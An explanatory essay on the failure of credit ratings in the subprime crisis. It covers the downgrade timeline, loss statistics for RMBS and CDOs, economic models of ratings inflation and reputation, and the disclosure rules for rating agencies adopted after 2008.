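The agencies began downgrading subprime bonds in bulk on July 10, 2007. That morning S&P warned that it might downgrade 612 tranches of RMBS from late 2005 and 2006. In the afternoon Moody's downgraded 399 tranches from 2006, along with 52 second-mortgage tranches from 2005. The next day Moody's put 184 CDO tranches under review, and on July 12 S&P downgraded 498 of the 612 tranches. National house prices were then only about 4% below their peak.

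These first downgrades covered little of the market. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the value of the 399 tranches Moody's downgraded at $5.3 billion, or 1.3% of first-mortgage RMBS from 2006. All but one had started at Baa (Moody's equivalent of BBB) or lower. Moody's downgraded many more Baa bonds in October, and by the middle of 2008 it had downgraded over 90% of the Baa bonds from 2006. Until then, it downgraded almost no Aaa RMBS.

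Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Moody's downgraded 885 tranches of structured products of all kinds in 2006, 6,801 in 2007 and 29,545 in the first nine months of 2008. Nearly a third of the tranches downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been rated AAA. The average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008; a five-notch downgrade takes a bond from AAA to A. In the corporate bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002, the average rating change on a corporate bond was only 1.8 notches.

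Moody's kept issuing top ratings after the downgrades began. It rated another $119 billion of RMBS and $51 billion of CDOs after July 10, 2007, about 90% of them Aaa. By mid-2009 it had downgraded virtually all the Aaa and Baa RMBS from the second half of 2007. These ratings are the hardest to excuse because Moody's had already seen how badly the 2006 loans were performing.

### The ABX index fell months earlier

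Traders had reacted well before the agencies. The ABX, launched in January 2006, was a set of price indexes for credit default swaps on subprime RMBS. The buyer of a credit default swap makes regular payments, and the seller covers the loss if the bond defaults. Each index followed 20 tranches with the same original rating. It started at 100 and fell as traders came to expect more defaults.

On February 27, 2007, the index for BBB tranches from the second half of 2006 was at 67.13. Moody's main round of Baa downgrades came almost eight months later. The AAA indexes first fell sharply in August and November 2007, but Moody's did not downgrade many Aaa tranches until mid-2008.

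Prices reflect fear and the reward investors demand for taking risk, as well as expected losses, so a fall of 33 points does not mean that traders expected to lose 33% of their principal. But even if expected losses accounted for only a tenth of the fall, they would be 3.3% of principal, nearly four times Moody's five-year limit for a Baa2 rating.

An agency that wants stable ratings has good reason to ignore one bad week in the market, but not eight bad months. Prices were also a poor guide later. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2013) observe in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs* that trading in some securities practically stopped during the crisis, and that the few sales seemed to be at prices well below the securities' intrinsic value. They think this was especially true of mortgage CDOs, possibly because buyers feared that the current holders knew more than they did.

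### Downgrades, impairments and losses

A downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion, while an impairment is a failure to pay what the bond promised. A count of impairments doesn't show how large they were, because a $100 million tranche that falls $1 short counts the same as one that loses everything.

The Commission's staff tracked both for securities issued in 2006, using Moody's ratings and counting only missed principal as impairment.

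| Security and original rating | Downgraded by 2010 | Impaired by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS, Aaa | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| RMBS, Baa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDOs, Aaa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDOs, Baa | Over 90% | Over 90% |

About seven in eight of the Aaa RMBS that Moody's downgraded had not missed any principal by 2010, but the downgrades may still have been justified. Aaa tranches are the last to bear losses, so some could still have failed later, and a bond can deserve a BB rating without ever defaulting.

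The downgrades gave investors in Baa RMBS more warning than investors in Baa CDO tranches. Many Baa RMBS missed principal payments in April and October 2008, six months to a year after the main downgrades. Moody's downgraded Baa CDO tranches at about the time they stopped paying.

*In Conversation* (Adelson and Gluck, 2019) estimates that US home loans lost about $1 trillion from 2007 through 2016. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) has the most detailed count of CDO losses. It identified 727 CDOs of asset-backed securities issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion, and estimated that investors would lose $420 billion of principal, or 65%. About $296 billion, or 46% of principal, had already been lost by March 2011, and the paper estimated the rest from the value of what the CDOs still held.

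Losses on CDOs could exceed losses on the underlying bonds because many CDOs held credit default swaps on those bonds instead of the bonds themselves. Several CDOs could therefore lose money on the same bond. Cordell and colleagues found that $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds had become $140 billion of CDO assets in this way.

Many CDOs had two AAA layers, and the junior one took losses before the senior one. The table shows the average share of principal that each layer lost, including estimated future losses.

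| Year of issue | Senior AAA | Junior AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 4% | 10% |
| 2003 | 16% | 44% |
| 2005 | 44% | 83% |
| 2006 | 67% | 94% |
| 2007 | 76% | 93% |

### How wrong the AAA ratings were

Some economists think the failure of mortgage ratings has been exaggerated. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that mortgage bonds issued by private banks did relatively well overall, even during the crisis, and that most of the losses on subprime and Alt-A bonds fell on tranches rated below AAA. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, accepts this finding but also cites several studies of how badly CDOs did, including *The role of ABS CDOs in the financial crisis* (Cordell, Feldberg and Sass, 2019).

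Both findings can be true, because they concern different securities. Suppose a subprime pool loses 30% of its balance, about what Moody's expected in February 2009 for pools from 2006. Excess spread absorbs perhaps 4.5 points of this. Cordell and colleagues put the average credit support of AAA subprime tranches at 23%, so the junior layers absorb another 23 points. The remaining 2.5 points fall on AAA tranches that make up 77% of the pool:

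2.5 / 77 ≈ 3.2%

The AAA holders lose 3.2% of their principal, while the BBB holders lose all of theirs. A CDO that owns only those BBB tranches loses everything, so the holders of its own AAA layer also lose all their principal.

Much smaller losses would have wiped out such a CDO. In early 2007, analysts generally expected subprime pools to lose 3% to 5%. Cordell and colleagues calculate that, excluding excess spread, pool losses had to reach roughly five to eight times the expected level before AAA subprime bonds lost money, but only about 1.5 to 2.5 times that level to make a CDO of BBB tranches worthless.

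A loss of 3.2% sounds small for the worst housing crash since the Depression. Whether it is small enough for an Aaa rating depends on how likely the crash was. If a bond loses money only in a crash, then

expected loss = chance of a crash × loss in a crash

Moody's five-year limit on expected loss for an Aaa rating was 0.0016%. A bond that would lose 3.2% in a crash therefore deserved an Aaa only if the chance of a crash within five years was below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. In 2005 Lehman's analysts had put the chance of a much milder crash, in which a pool would lose about 17%, at 5%. A loss of that size would not reach the AAA bonds in this example, but it would wipe out BBB tranches and the CDOs made from them.

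The table applies the same test to the 2006 CDOs, using their average losses. Its last column assumes a 5% chance of a crash for every security, which is probably too high for the mortgage bonds. At 1%, those bonds would have earned an Aa2 rating.

| Security | Loss in a crash | Highest chance of a crash that allows Aaa | Rating if the chance was 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA subprime RMBS in the example | 3.2% | 1 in 2,000 | A2 |
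| Senior AAA CDO tranche | 67% | 1 in 42,000 | Ba2 |
| Junior AAA CDO tranche | 94% | 1 in 59,000 | Ba3 |

S&P's standard was easier for the mortgage bonds to meet, because it counted defaults regardless of their size. If AAA bonds should default no more than 0.1% of the time over five years, and a crash makes 10% of AAA RMBS default, the rating is sound as long as the chance of a crash is no more than 1%. If a crash makes 80% of AAA CDOs default, the chance can be no more than one in 800.

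One crash is not enough to tell whether its probability was 5% or 0.5%, so the AAA ratings on mortgage bonds are open to debate. Most of these bonds were probably overrated, but only by a few notches, and their holders generally got nearly all of their principal back. The CDO ratings were clearly too high. An agency could have justified them in 2006 only by believing that a national housing crash was almost impossible, when Moody's own economic research company was forecasting the first national fall in house prices since the Depression.

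### Whether the ratings still ranked risk

A weaker defense of the agencies is that they ranked securities correctly by risk, even though they misjudged how risky they were. This is largely true for mortgage bonds. By 2010, more than 80% of the Baa tranches from 2006 had missed principal payments, compared with fewer than 10% of the Aaa tranches.

But much of that ordering required no skill, because within a single deal the AAA tranche cannot lose principal until the tranches below it are gone. Someone who knew nothing about mortgages could have ranked the tranches correctly by labeling the top one AAA and one near the bottom BBB. The better test is whether ratings correctly ranked tranches from different deals. Ashcraft and his coauthors found a link between credit support and later defaults, which suggests that the agencies had some success in comparing the risk of different mortgage pools.

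Ratings were much less reliable in ranking the risk of CDO tranches than that of mortgage bonds. An Aaa CDO tranche from 2006 was about as likely to miss principal as a Baa mortgage bond from the same year, and several times as likely as an Aaa mortgage bond. Below AAA, average losses on CDO tranches barely differed by original rating, at 91% for AA, 93% for A, and 91% for BBB.

Investors could also have learned something about the risk of CDO tranches from their interest rates. Cordell and colleagues found that among floating-rate AAA tranches, those that paid more above the benchmark rate went on to lose more, even after accounting for other features of the deal. Buyers were being paid for extra risk that the rating did not reflect. In most cases, a tranche's losses depended little on which agencies had rated it, as one would expect if all three had made similar mistakes.

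Even a perfect ranking of bonds would not have been enough for the people who used ratings, because a bank's capital requirement depended on each bond's grade rather than its rank.

### Why downgrading everything at once did extra damage

In 2007 and 2008, the likely buyers of downgraded bonds held similar bonds themselves and were subject to the same rules as the sellers. In an ordinary year, when an agency downgrades one company's bonds, a holder who has to sell can usually find a buyer whose own investments are fine.

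Capital requirements were one source of pressure. A BB mortgage bond required ten times as much capital as an AAA one. Suppose a bank has just enough capital for its AAA mortgage bonds, and a quarter of them fall to BB. The requirement for the whole holding becomes

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25

times what it was, even if every bond is still paying. To get back to the old requirement by selling the downgraded bonds, the bank would have to sell nine-tenths of them. If many banks do this together, prices fall, and each bank's losses on the sales reduce the capital it was trying to protect.

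Private contracts added to the pressure because many contained rating triggers, clauses that required a firm to hand over collateral or repay a debt early after a downgrade. In 2008, such clauses required MBIA, a bond insurer, to post $4.5 billion in collateral and pay another $2.9 billion for contracts that ended early.

The insurance company AIG had sold credit default swaps on the most senior layers of CDOs. It had used its own models to decide how much of this risk to take, rather than simply trusting the agencies. But its contracts required it to post collateral after downgrades, and the Commission's staff call these demands a proximate cause of the problems that led the government to step in. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in exchange for a 79.9% stake. All three agencies had rated AIG in the A range until days before.

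Ratings also depended on other ratings. In December 2007 S&P reaffirmed the AAA ratings of the bond insurers MBIA and Ambac, partly because the CDOs they had insured were rated AAA or better. When the agencies later downgraded insurers like these, the bonds they had insured lost their top ratings too. Banks that held those bonds then needed more capital, and money market funds that could own only highly rated assets had to sell while prices were falling.

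The losses were concentrated in firms that had kept the tranches they thought safest. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, the biggest CDO losses fell on arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA. By January 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written off $520 billion, according to a tally by Benmelech and Dlugosz. CDOs of asset-backed securities accounted for $218 billion of that, or 42%, and AIG alone had written off $33.2 billion on them.

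Miller argues that the 2001 capital rule helped put these tranches on banks' books. CDO issuance by US commercial banks shifted around the time regulators first released the rule, but issuance by investment banks, which were not subject to it, did not. Miller also estimated the cost of insuring each bank's short-term debt, as a measure of distress. From mid-2008 this cost was about $2 billion higher on average for banks that reported holding CDOs. This is weak evidence that the CDOs caused the distress, because only a handful of banks reported holding them, and they did so for little more than a year.

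The damage from the downgrades is also hard to separate from the damage from the losses behind them. The ABX had fallen long before most of the downgrades, and banks that valued their bonds at market prices would have reported large losses even if the agencies had done nothing. The case that downgrades did separate harm is strongest for the AAA mortgage bonds, because holders faced higher capital requirements and collateral demands on many bonds that kept paying.

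## When reputation fails to keep a rating agency honest

Rating agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would hurt their own business. A rating lowers an issuer's borrowing costs only if investors trust the agency, so an agency that lost their trust would soon lose its customers. By this reasoning, no agency would risk a business worth billions for a $500,000 fee on one CDO.

Reputation can keep a rating agency honest only if investors find out that a rating was inflated and can take their business elsewhere.

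### When inflating ratings pays

Suppose an honest agency earns a profit of *P* each year, and inflating its ratings would add *g*. In any year when it inflates, there is a probability *q* that investors find out. From the next year on, the agency then loses a share *L* of its business for good. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a dollar of profit next year. The lost business is therefore worth

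*dLP* + *d*²*LP* + *d*³*LP* + ... = *dLP*/(1 − *d*)

today. The agency bears this cost with probability *q*, so inflating pays if

*g* > *dqLP*/(1 − *d*)

The condition is the same whether the agency plans to inflate ratings for one year or until investors notice. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the smallest gain that makes inflating worthwhile if *d* is 0.9.

| Yearly chance of detection (*q*) | Share of business lost (*L*) | Gain needed |
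|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 4.5 years' honest profit |
| 5% | 100% | 0.45 years' |
| 5% | 30% | 0.135 years' |

An agency that investors would probably catch within a year or two stays honest unless dishonesty would increase its profit enormously. In the last row, a 14% increase is enough to make an agency dishonest.

Investors are unlikely to detect overrated bonds that fail only in a downturn, because until then these bonds perform as well as sound ones. *Believe Only What You See*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats ease of detection as the main difference between the agencies' two businesses. It assumes that investors can verify ratings of ordinary bonds but effectively cannot verify those of structured products.

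The loss of business is small when all the agencies fail together, because investors have no better agency to turn to. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed after Enron did, and its clients could hire other large auditors. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) observe in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies in the financial crisis. Before 2007, new competitors found it hard to enter the ratings market, and the agencies faced little legal risk. *Ratings Reform* (2014), an article in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, suggests that an agency may knowingly trade reputation for revenue as long as these conditions hold.

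The formula doesn't account for ratings staying in force for years. Suppose a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year and exposes any inflated rating from the previous five years, after which the agency loses all its business. An agency with no inflated ratings would need a gain of about 1.7 years' profit to start inflating, because a crash in any of the next five years would expose it. But if it also inflated last year, a crash in any of the next four years would expose it anyway. Another year of inflation adds only the risk of a crash in the fifth year, so a gain of 0.24 years' profit is enough. Unless the penalty grows with the number of bad ratings, an agency needs a much smaller gain to keep inflating than to start.

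Managers may also look less far ahead than the firm's owners do. A manager who expects to leave in three years might count only three years of lost profits, worth about 2.4*P* today instead of 9*P*. With a 5% chance of detection, the gain needed falls from 0.45*P* to 0.12*P*.

### Agencies that inflate knowingly

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, modeled an agency with no competitors and found that concern for its reputation would keep it honest only if a large enough share of its income came from something other than rating complex products. The formula above can give a similar result. If inflating ratings would double the profit on complex products, *g* equals the honest profit on those products. If the agency has a 5% chance of being caught and would then lose all its business, inflating pays once complex products bring in more than 45% of its profit.

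When complex products are a major source of income, the agency in this model is too lax at least some of the time. If its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings, because investors who trust the agency will pay more for a bond with an inflated rating. This can lead to a cycle in which an agency rates accurately until investors trust it and then exploits their trust. A long record of accurate ratings would then be poor evidence that the next ones will be accurate.

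Mathis and colleagues support the model by reporting that the share of subprime RMBS rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. This fits only part of the history, because Ashcraft and coauthors found that rating standards for these bonds tightened relative to risk until the end of 2004.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds investors who differ in how far they trust ratings. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on how the investments perform.

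In this model half of all investments are good and never default, while the other half are bad and default with probability *p*. The agency receives a signal about each investment that is correct with probability *e*. It collects its fee only if the issuer buys the rating, and no issuer buys a bad one. If the agency gives a good rating after a bad signal, investors catch it only if the investment really is bad and then defaults, which has a probability of *ep*. If its reputation is worth *R*, it inflates when

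fee > *epR*

If *e* is 80% and *p* is 10%, an agency that inflates a rating has an 8% chance of getting caught. If its reputation is worth $30 per investor, the expected cost of inflating the rating is $2.40 per investor.

The fee depends on how many investors are trusting. Suppose that an issuer without a rating could sell one unit to every investor for $4. With a good rating, it could sell two units to each trusting investor for $5 apiece, while sophisticated investors would refuse to pay that much. If 60% of investors are trusting, the rating brings in

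2 × 0.6 × $5 = $6

per investor, so the issuer will pay up to $2 for it. That is less than $2.40, and the agency stays honest. If 80% are trusting, the issuer will pay up to $4 and the agency inflates. It also inflates with 60% trusting investors if *p* falls to 5%, because the expected cost drops to $1.20. Bolton and colleagues expect both changes in a boom, when investors check less and defaults are rarer.

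More accurate rating models do not necessarily make the agency more honest. They make it more likely that a bad signal about a product is correct and that an inflated rating will be followed by a default, but they also make trusting investors willing to pay more for a highly rated product.

The model favors the reputation argument by assuming that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption the paper describes as "somewhat extreme". Investors, courts and economists argued over this question for years after 2007. If investors cannot tell, they must either punish honest mistakes too or leave some lies unpunished.

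Bolton and colleagues also draw too strong a conclusion about tranches. They find that dividing an investment into tranches serves only to deceive trusting investors. But investors in their model do not mind risk for its own sake, so the model leaves out the legitimate use of tranches to serve investors who want safer bonds than others do.

### Agencies that spend less on accuracy in a boom

Ratings can also get worse without anyone lying. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, an agency decides how much to pay its analysts. All analysts recognize good investments, but better-paid analysts miss fewer bad ones. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors abandon the agency forever.

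Missing a bad investment earns the agency a fee *F*, because issuers do not pay for bad ratings. It also creates a probability *p* of losing the agency's future business, worth *V*. The benefit of spotting one bad investment is therefore

*dpV* − *F*

The next table compares a recession with a boom, using made-up numbers. The value of future business, *dV*, is 30 ordinary fees in both.

| | Recession | Boom |
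|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad investment defaults | 10% | 5% |
| Fee | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Benefit of spotting one bad investment | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Share of investments that are bad | 40% | 20% |
| Average benefit of perfect analysis, per investment | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The benefit of perfect analysis falls by more than 90%, although no single change is extreme. Good analysts also cost more in a boom. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro quote a newspaper report that investment banks offered million-dollar pay packages to people who had earned much less at the agencies. They also quote an S&P employee who wrote in October 2006 that the agency was on "a downward spiral of morale, analytical leadership/quality and client service".

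These results depend on how long the agency expects the boom to last. A temporary rise in fees makes the agency careless, because it can collect the higher fees now and risks only ordinary business later. A permanent rise also makes its future business more valuable, so the overall effect on its care could go either way. If booms last longer, the model predicts more accurate ratings in both good times and bad. The model is therefore awkward to apply to 2005 and 2006, because an agency that expected house prices to keep rising would have had more valuable future business to protect, although it would also have thought defaults less likely.

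### Inflated ratings from honest agencies

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) ask why people began to worry about biased ratings only long after the 1970s, when issuers started paying for them. If shopping for ratings causes bias, investors should have noticed it sooner, unless something had changed. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the assets became more complex. Issuance of CDOs backed by structured products rose from less than $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

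The agencies in this model are honest, and their estimates are right on average. The more complex an asset is, the more their estimates differ. An issuer can see two ratings and decide which to publish. If each estimate of a bond's value has a random error with a standard deviation of $1, the higher of the two overstates the value by $0.56 on average. If the standard deviation is $10, the average overstatement is $5.64, and a third agency to choose from raises it to $8.46.

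Hiding a rating has a cost, because investors learn more from two ratings than from one and pay more when they are less uncertain. For a simple asset, the two ratings are so close that the issuer does better by publishing both, but past a certain level of complexity it does better by publishing only the higher one. An issuer that plans to shop for ratings may even prefer a more complex asset, since its ratings will differ more. If an asset is extremely complex, however, investors give its ratings little weight, so the issuer has less reason to buy them.

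Investors could correct for this bias if they knew about it. In the model, they do not know that assets have become more complex, so they keep trusting ratings until enough data accumulates to reveal the problem. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that the errors before 2007 might have been bad luck. They think it will take until "the far future" to establish bias statistically, because the products were so new and their returns are closely linked over time.

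Shopping of this kind can't be the main explanation for biased ratings of mortgage CDOs, since most had ratings from both major agencies. But the model shows that published ratings could still have been biased even if every analyst had been honest.

### Ratings that investors do not need to believe

All of these models assume that investors use ratings to learn about risk. Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, consider investors who also want high ratings because regulators reward them. Suppose a bank must hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million BBB bond but only $1.6 million if the bond is AAA, the five-to-one ratio in the 2001 rule. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowing, the AAA rating saves

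$6.4 million × 10% = $640,000

a year. That is more than the one-time fee for rating an average CDO, and the bank saves it even if everyone knows that the bond deserves BBB.

Opp and colleagues find that rules favoring highly rated bonds always increase the volume of such bonds but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, a rating agency stops gathering information and inflates ratings to help investors reduce the burden of regulation. Reputation does little to prevent this, because the agency's customers want the inflated ratings. Regulators would have to punish the agency themselves or stop using its ratings.

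Stronger demand for high ratings does not always lead to more rating inflation. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* models an agency whose customers include investors that are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. In the model, inflation can disappear when this restriction is very loose or very tight, and appear only in between.

In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley defend the reputation argument. In their model, reputation ensures ratings reflect sound assessments, although some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal every rating they buy. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the issuer-pays model. Their view is easier to accept for corporate bonds, whose failures are spread over many years, than for mortgage CDOs, where investors learned almost nothing until a single crash.

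### Whether investors were fooled

Ratings inflation depends on trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model, but in Opp and colleagues' model it can occur even when no one is fooled. There is evidence for both. Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs' interest rates at issue did not reflect how far the agencies' ratings exceeded what their own models supported, although this excess predicted later downgrades. Investors who had understood the excess should have demanded more interest.

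Yet among AAA CDO tranches, those that paid more interest later lost more, so some buyers must have recognized some of the risk. This pattern would arise if some investors were trusting and others sophisticated, or if banks knowingly bought the riskiest bonds that qualified for the AAA capital requirement. Interest rate data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether competition helps

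A second agency gives investors more information and an alternative if the first one fails them, but it also lets issuers shop for the more favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues find that for a broad range of assumptions two agencies serve the market worse than one, mainly because of this shopping. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, adding agencies makes the bias in ratings worse.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find that competition could make ratings either more or less accurate. A monopolist gains more from exploiting its reputation now, but it also has more to lose later. An agency with a rival has an extra reason to be accurate, because the rival might lose its reputation and leave it with the whole market. This incentive would be weaker if the rivals used similar methods and were likely to fail together, as the agencies did in 2007.

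The evidence on competition between rating agencies is also mixed. In research that Griffin and colleagues review, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that competition from Fitch made Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings more generous and less accurate. Another study found that insurance companies' ratings improved when a new agency entered the market. Han Xia found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors.

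Who pays the new agency may explain part of the difference. Fitch competed with Moody's and S&P for issuers' fees, so it gave issuers another agency where they could seek a favorable rating. Investors paid Egan-Jones for a separate opinion, which could expose a generous rating. Scrutiny by stock analysts also seems to restrain ratings. When a company lost one of the analysts who followed it, its credit rating rose by about half a notch. Few analysts outside the agencies followed CDOs, so this check hardly existed where the worst rating errors occurred.

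### Tests of ratings in booms

Evidence from several studies is consistent with the prediction that ratings are worse in booms. Standards for mortgage bonds declined after 2004, and Griffin and Tang found that the amount of AAA ratings that S&P allowed beyond its CDO model grew substantially between 2003 and 2007. Chenghuan Sean Chu and Marc Rysman (2019) estimated that agencies' incentives caused an important distortion in favor of issuers in the ratings of bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and that this distortion became smaller after the crisis.

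Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study in which Cornaggia and coauthors examined Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, excluding bonds that the issuer could repay early. Bonds with the same rating performed differently depending on how much revenue their type brought Moody's. Structured products were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and had unusually high default rates.

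The long period makes this result look stronger than it is, because most failures of structured products came from one housing crash. These products were also new and complex, and the crash would have produced a link between revenue and defaults even if Moody's had made only honest mistakes in rating them.

Fees may not explain all of the errors made in booms. Becker, Bos and Roszbach (2019) studied credit ratings that a bank assigned to corporate borrowers for its own use. A bank has no reason to flatter its borrowers in private records, but these ratings also separated good borrowers from bad ones less well in good times. They found that less monitoring by the bank was not the cause. Some of the decline in accuracy may therefore be unavoidable, because weak and strong borrowers look more alike when the economy is doing well.

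This objection applies to the ranking of borrowers more than to the overall level of ratings. An agency that knows risk is harder to judge in a boom could require more credit support to allow for the uncertainty, but after 2004 the agencies required less.

### What S&P did after losing its customers

In 2011, S&P lost all its new business rating "fusion" commercial mortgage-backed securities. These bonds combine loans on large and small properties, such as offices, hotels and shopping malls, and made up about a third of the market for commercial mortgage bonds. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) uses S&P's loss of business to study how an agency behaves after its reputation suffers.

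In December 2010, S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. It used the new method to set ratings but published figures from the old one. In July 2011, investors' questions led S&P to discover the inconsistency. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was almost complete, and the deal collapsed. For more than a year afterward, no one hired S&P to rate fusion bonds.

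S&P returned in 2012 with new criteria that some investors considered lenient. To measure the change, Baghai and Becker compared its ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches, so differences in the quality of the bonds could not affect the result. S&P's ratings became 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than the others'. The difference was greater for large deals and for the most valuable customers, issuers that sold many such bonds. There was no such change in S&P's ratings of other commercial mortgage bonds, where it had not lost its business.

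*Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that S&P recovered part of its business as it eased its standards. This is good evidence that an agency in need of customers will become more lenient, but it does not show that the new ratings were wrong. Some of the difference could also come from shopping, since issuers that had become reluctant to hire S&P might have used it only when its opinion was unusually favorable. That would raise its average published rating even if its standards had not changed. The new criteria make shopping less likely to be the whole explanation.

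The average change was also tiny compared with the errors of 2006, when many CDO tranches deserved ratings ten or more notches lower. The episode matters more because it implies that losing customers as a punishment can make an agency less honest, unless it loses so many that it has to close. In the simple formula, an agency that loses customers goes back to honest work with its remaining business. But an agency that has lost 80% of its business has only a fifth as much profit to protect. If it has a 5% chance of being caught and would then lose all its remaining business, the gain needed to make inflating ratings worthwhile falls from 0.45*P* to 0.09*P*, where *P* is its original profit.

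S&P also lost this business immediately after withdrawing ratings it had come to doubt. Investors had reason to be angry about the inconsistent figures, and issuers about the withdrawal, which had destroyed a deal. Under the issuer-pays model, an agency needs a good reputation with both groups, but an action that improves its reputation with investors can drive away the issuers who pay it.

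## Published track records after 2008

After the crisis, regulators tried to make it easier for investors to judge rating agencies. Agencies registered with the SEC must now publish the history of individual ratings, the main assumptions behind each new rating, and statistics on how their past ratings turned out.

### What agencies must publish

The statistics appear in Exhibit 1 of the SEC's *Form NRSRO* (2024), which agencies use to register and update every year. For each class of debt, an agency takes the ratings outstanding on a start date and reports what had happened to them one, three and ten years later. It must post the results free on its website within ten business days of filing. An agency too new to fill in a table must say so in its place. Morningstar, then a recent entrant in commercial mortgage ratings, had no ten-year table in its filing for 2015.

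In September 2009, the SEC required agencies to disclose individual rating histories and share the data behind a rating with their rivals, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Credit Rating Agencies to Disclose History of Ratings* (2009). A stricter 2014 version, in the eCFR's *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, requires each agency to publish the histories in a machine-readable file and update it at least monthly. An agency may wait 12 months before adding a rating change if the issuer paid for the rating, and 24 months otherwise. It may delete a history 15 years after disclosing that it had withdrawn the rating.

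The histories leave out much of the crisis because they need to cover only ratings that were outstanding three years before the rule took effect in June 2015, or that the agency issued later. A subprime bond that Moody's rated Aaa in 2006 and downgraded to Caa in 2009 can therefore first appear as Caa, with no sign that it was ever Aaa. A CDO that defaulted and lost its rating before mid-2012 need not appear.

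With each new rating or rating change, the agency must also publish a form that explains the rating. Among other things, the form has to state:

- any limits on the historical data;
- the expected probability of default and the expected loss in a default;
- the assumed default correlation, for structured products;
- the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong, with examples of their effect.

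This requirement does not apply if the issuer is foreign and the agency reasonably believes that all sales will take place outside the United States. Exhibit 2 of Form NRSRO covers another problem from before 2007. In it, agencies must explain whether they apply changes in their rating models to existing ratings, but they are not required to apply them.

In the EU, rating agencies send their data to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which regulates them. ESMA publishes performance statistics from a central repository, and since December 2016 its European Rating Platform has listed individual ratings and changes to them. Ratings that an agency produces only for paying investors are exempt from the platform. EU rating regulation does not cover private ratings that one client orders for its own use.

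### Reading a performance table

Egan-Jones, a small US agency, published *Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025), which covers its ratings through the end of 2024. The ten-year table for companies starts with the 1,138 that Egan-Jones rated at the end of 2014. Sixty of them were rated B+, four notches below investment grade.

| What had happened by the end of 2024 | Companies | Share |
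|---|---|---|
| The company still had a rating | 21 | 35% |
| The company had defaulted | 6 | 10% |
| Egan-Jones had withdrawn the rating for another reason | 33 | 55% |

The reported default rate of 10% includes all 33 companies whose ratings were withdrawn as non-defaults. If they defaulted as often as the other 27, the true rate would be 6/27, or 22%. Many withdrawals are harmless, since companies merge or repay their debts. The form includes defaults that came before a withdrawal, but an agency could easily miss a later one because it has stopped following the company.

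Egan-Jones also withdrew ratings more often for weaker companies. Over the decade, it withdrew almost half of its ratings below investment grade, compared with a little over a quarter of its investment-grade ratings, so the table is least complete for the companies most likely to default.

The AAA row contains a single company. Other agencies have small samples too: Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Exhibit 1. Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) lists seven financial institutions rated AAA at the end of 2023, all of which kept that rating for the next year. If *n* AAA ratings are independent and none defaults, the highest default rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

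1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of seven rated products defaults within five years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the five-year default rate is 35%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Hull's five-year figure for AAA bonds, an agency would need about 3,000 ratings with no defaults in five years. Even that would not be enough for structured products, because their defaults are not independent.

### How the tables can mislead

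Each table covers only a fixed period, which may have been calm. The ten-year tables that agencies filed in 2025 began at the end of 2014, so they no longer covered any of the housing crash. They included the 2020 pandemic but no long national fall in house prices.

The tables also omit the newest ratings, because each one includes only ratings that existed on its start date. If agencies had published the same tables in early 2007, even the one-year table would have started at the end of 2005 and excluded every bond issued in 2006.

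Agencies can count defaults differently, though the SEC's form limits this. Under the form, a rating counts as a default if the borrower missed a payment, the security's principal was written down, or the agency's own definition of default was met. A payment is missed only if it was due under the terms of the debt, so a borrower short of cash can add unpaid interest to the balance without defaulting if the loan allows it. Egan-Jones's own definition covers missed payments and bankruptcy filings but does not mention distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept new debt worth less than the old.

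The form has seven categories for structured products, so a table can combine new products with old ones. For example, a bond backed by mortgages on data centers goes in the same category as one backed by mortgages on hotels. Suppose an agency has 5,000 AAA ratings in that category, 50 of them on data-center bonds. If half of the data-center bonds defaulted and nothing else did, the table would show a default rate of 0.5%.

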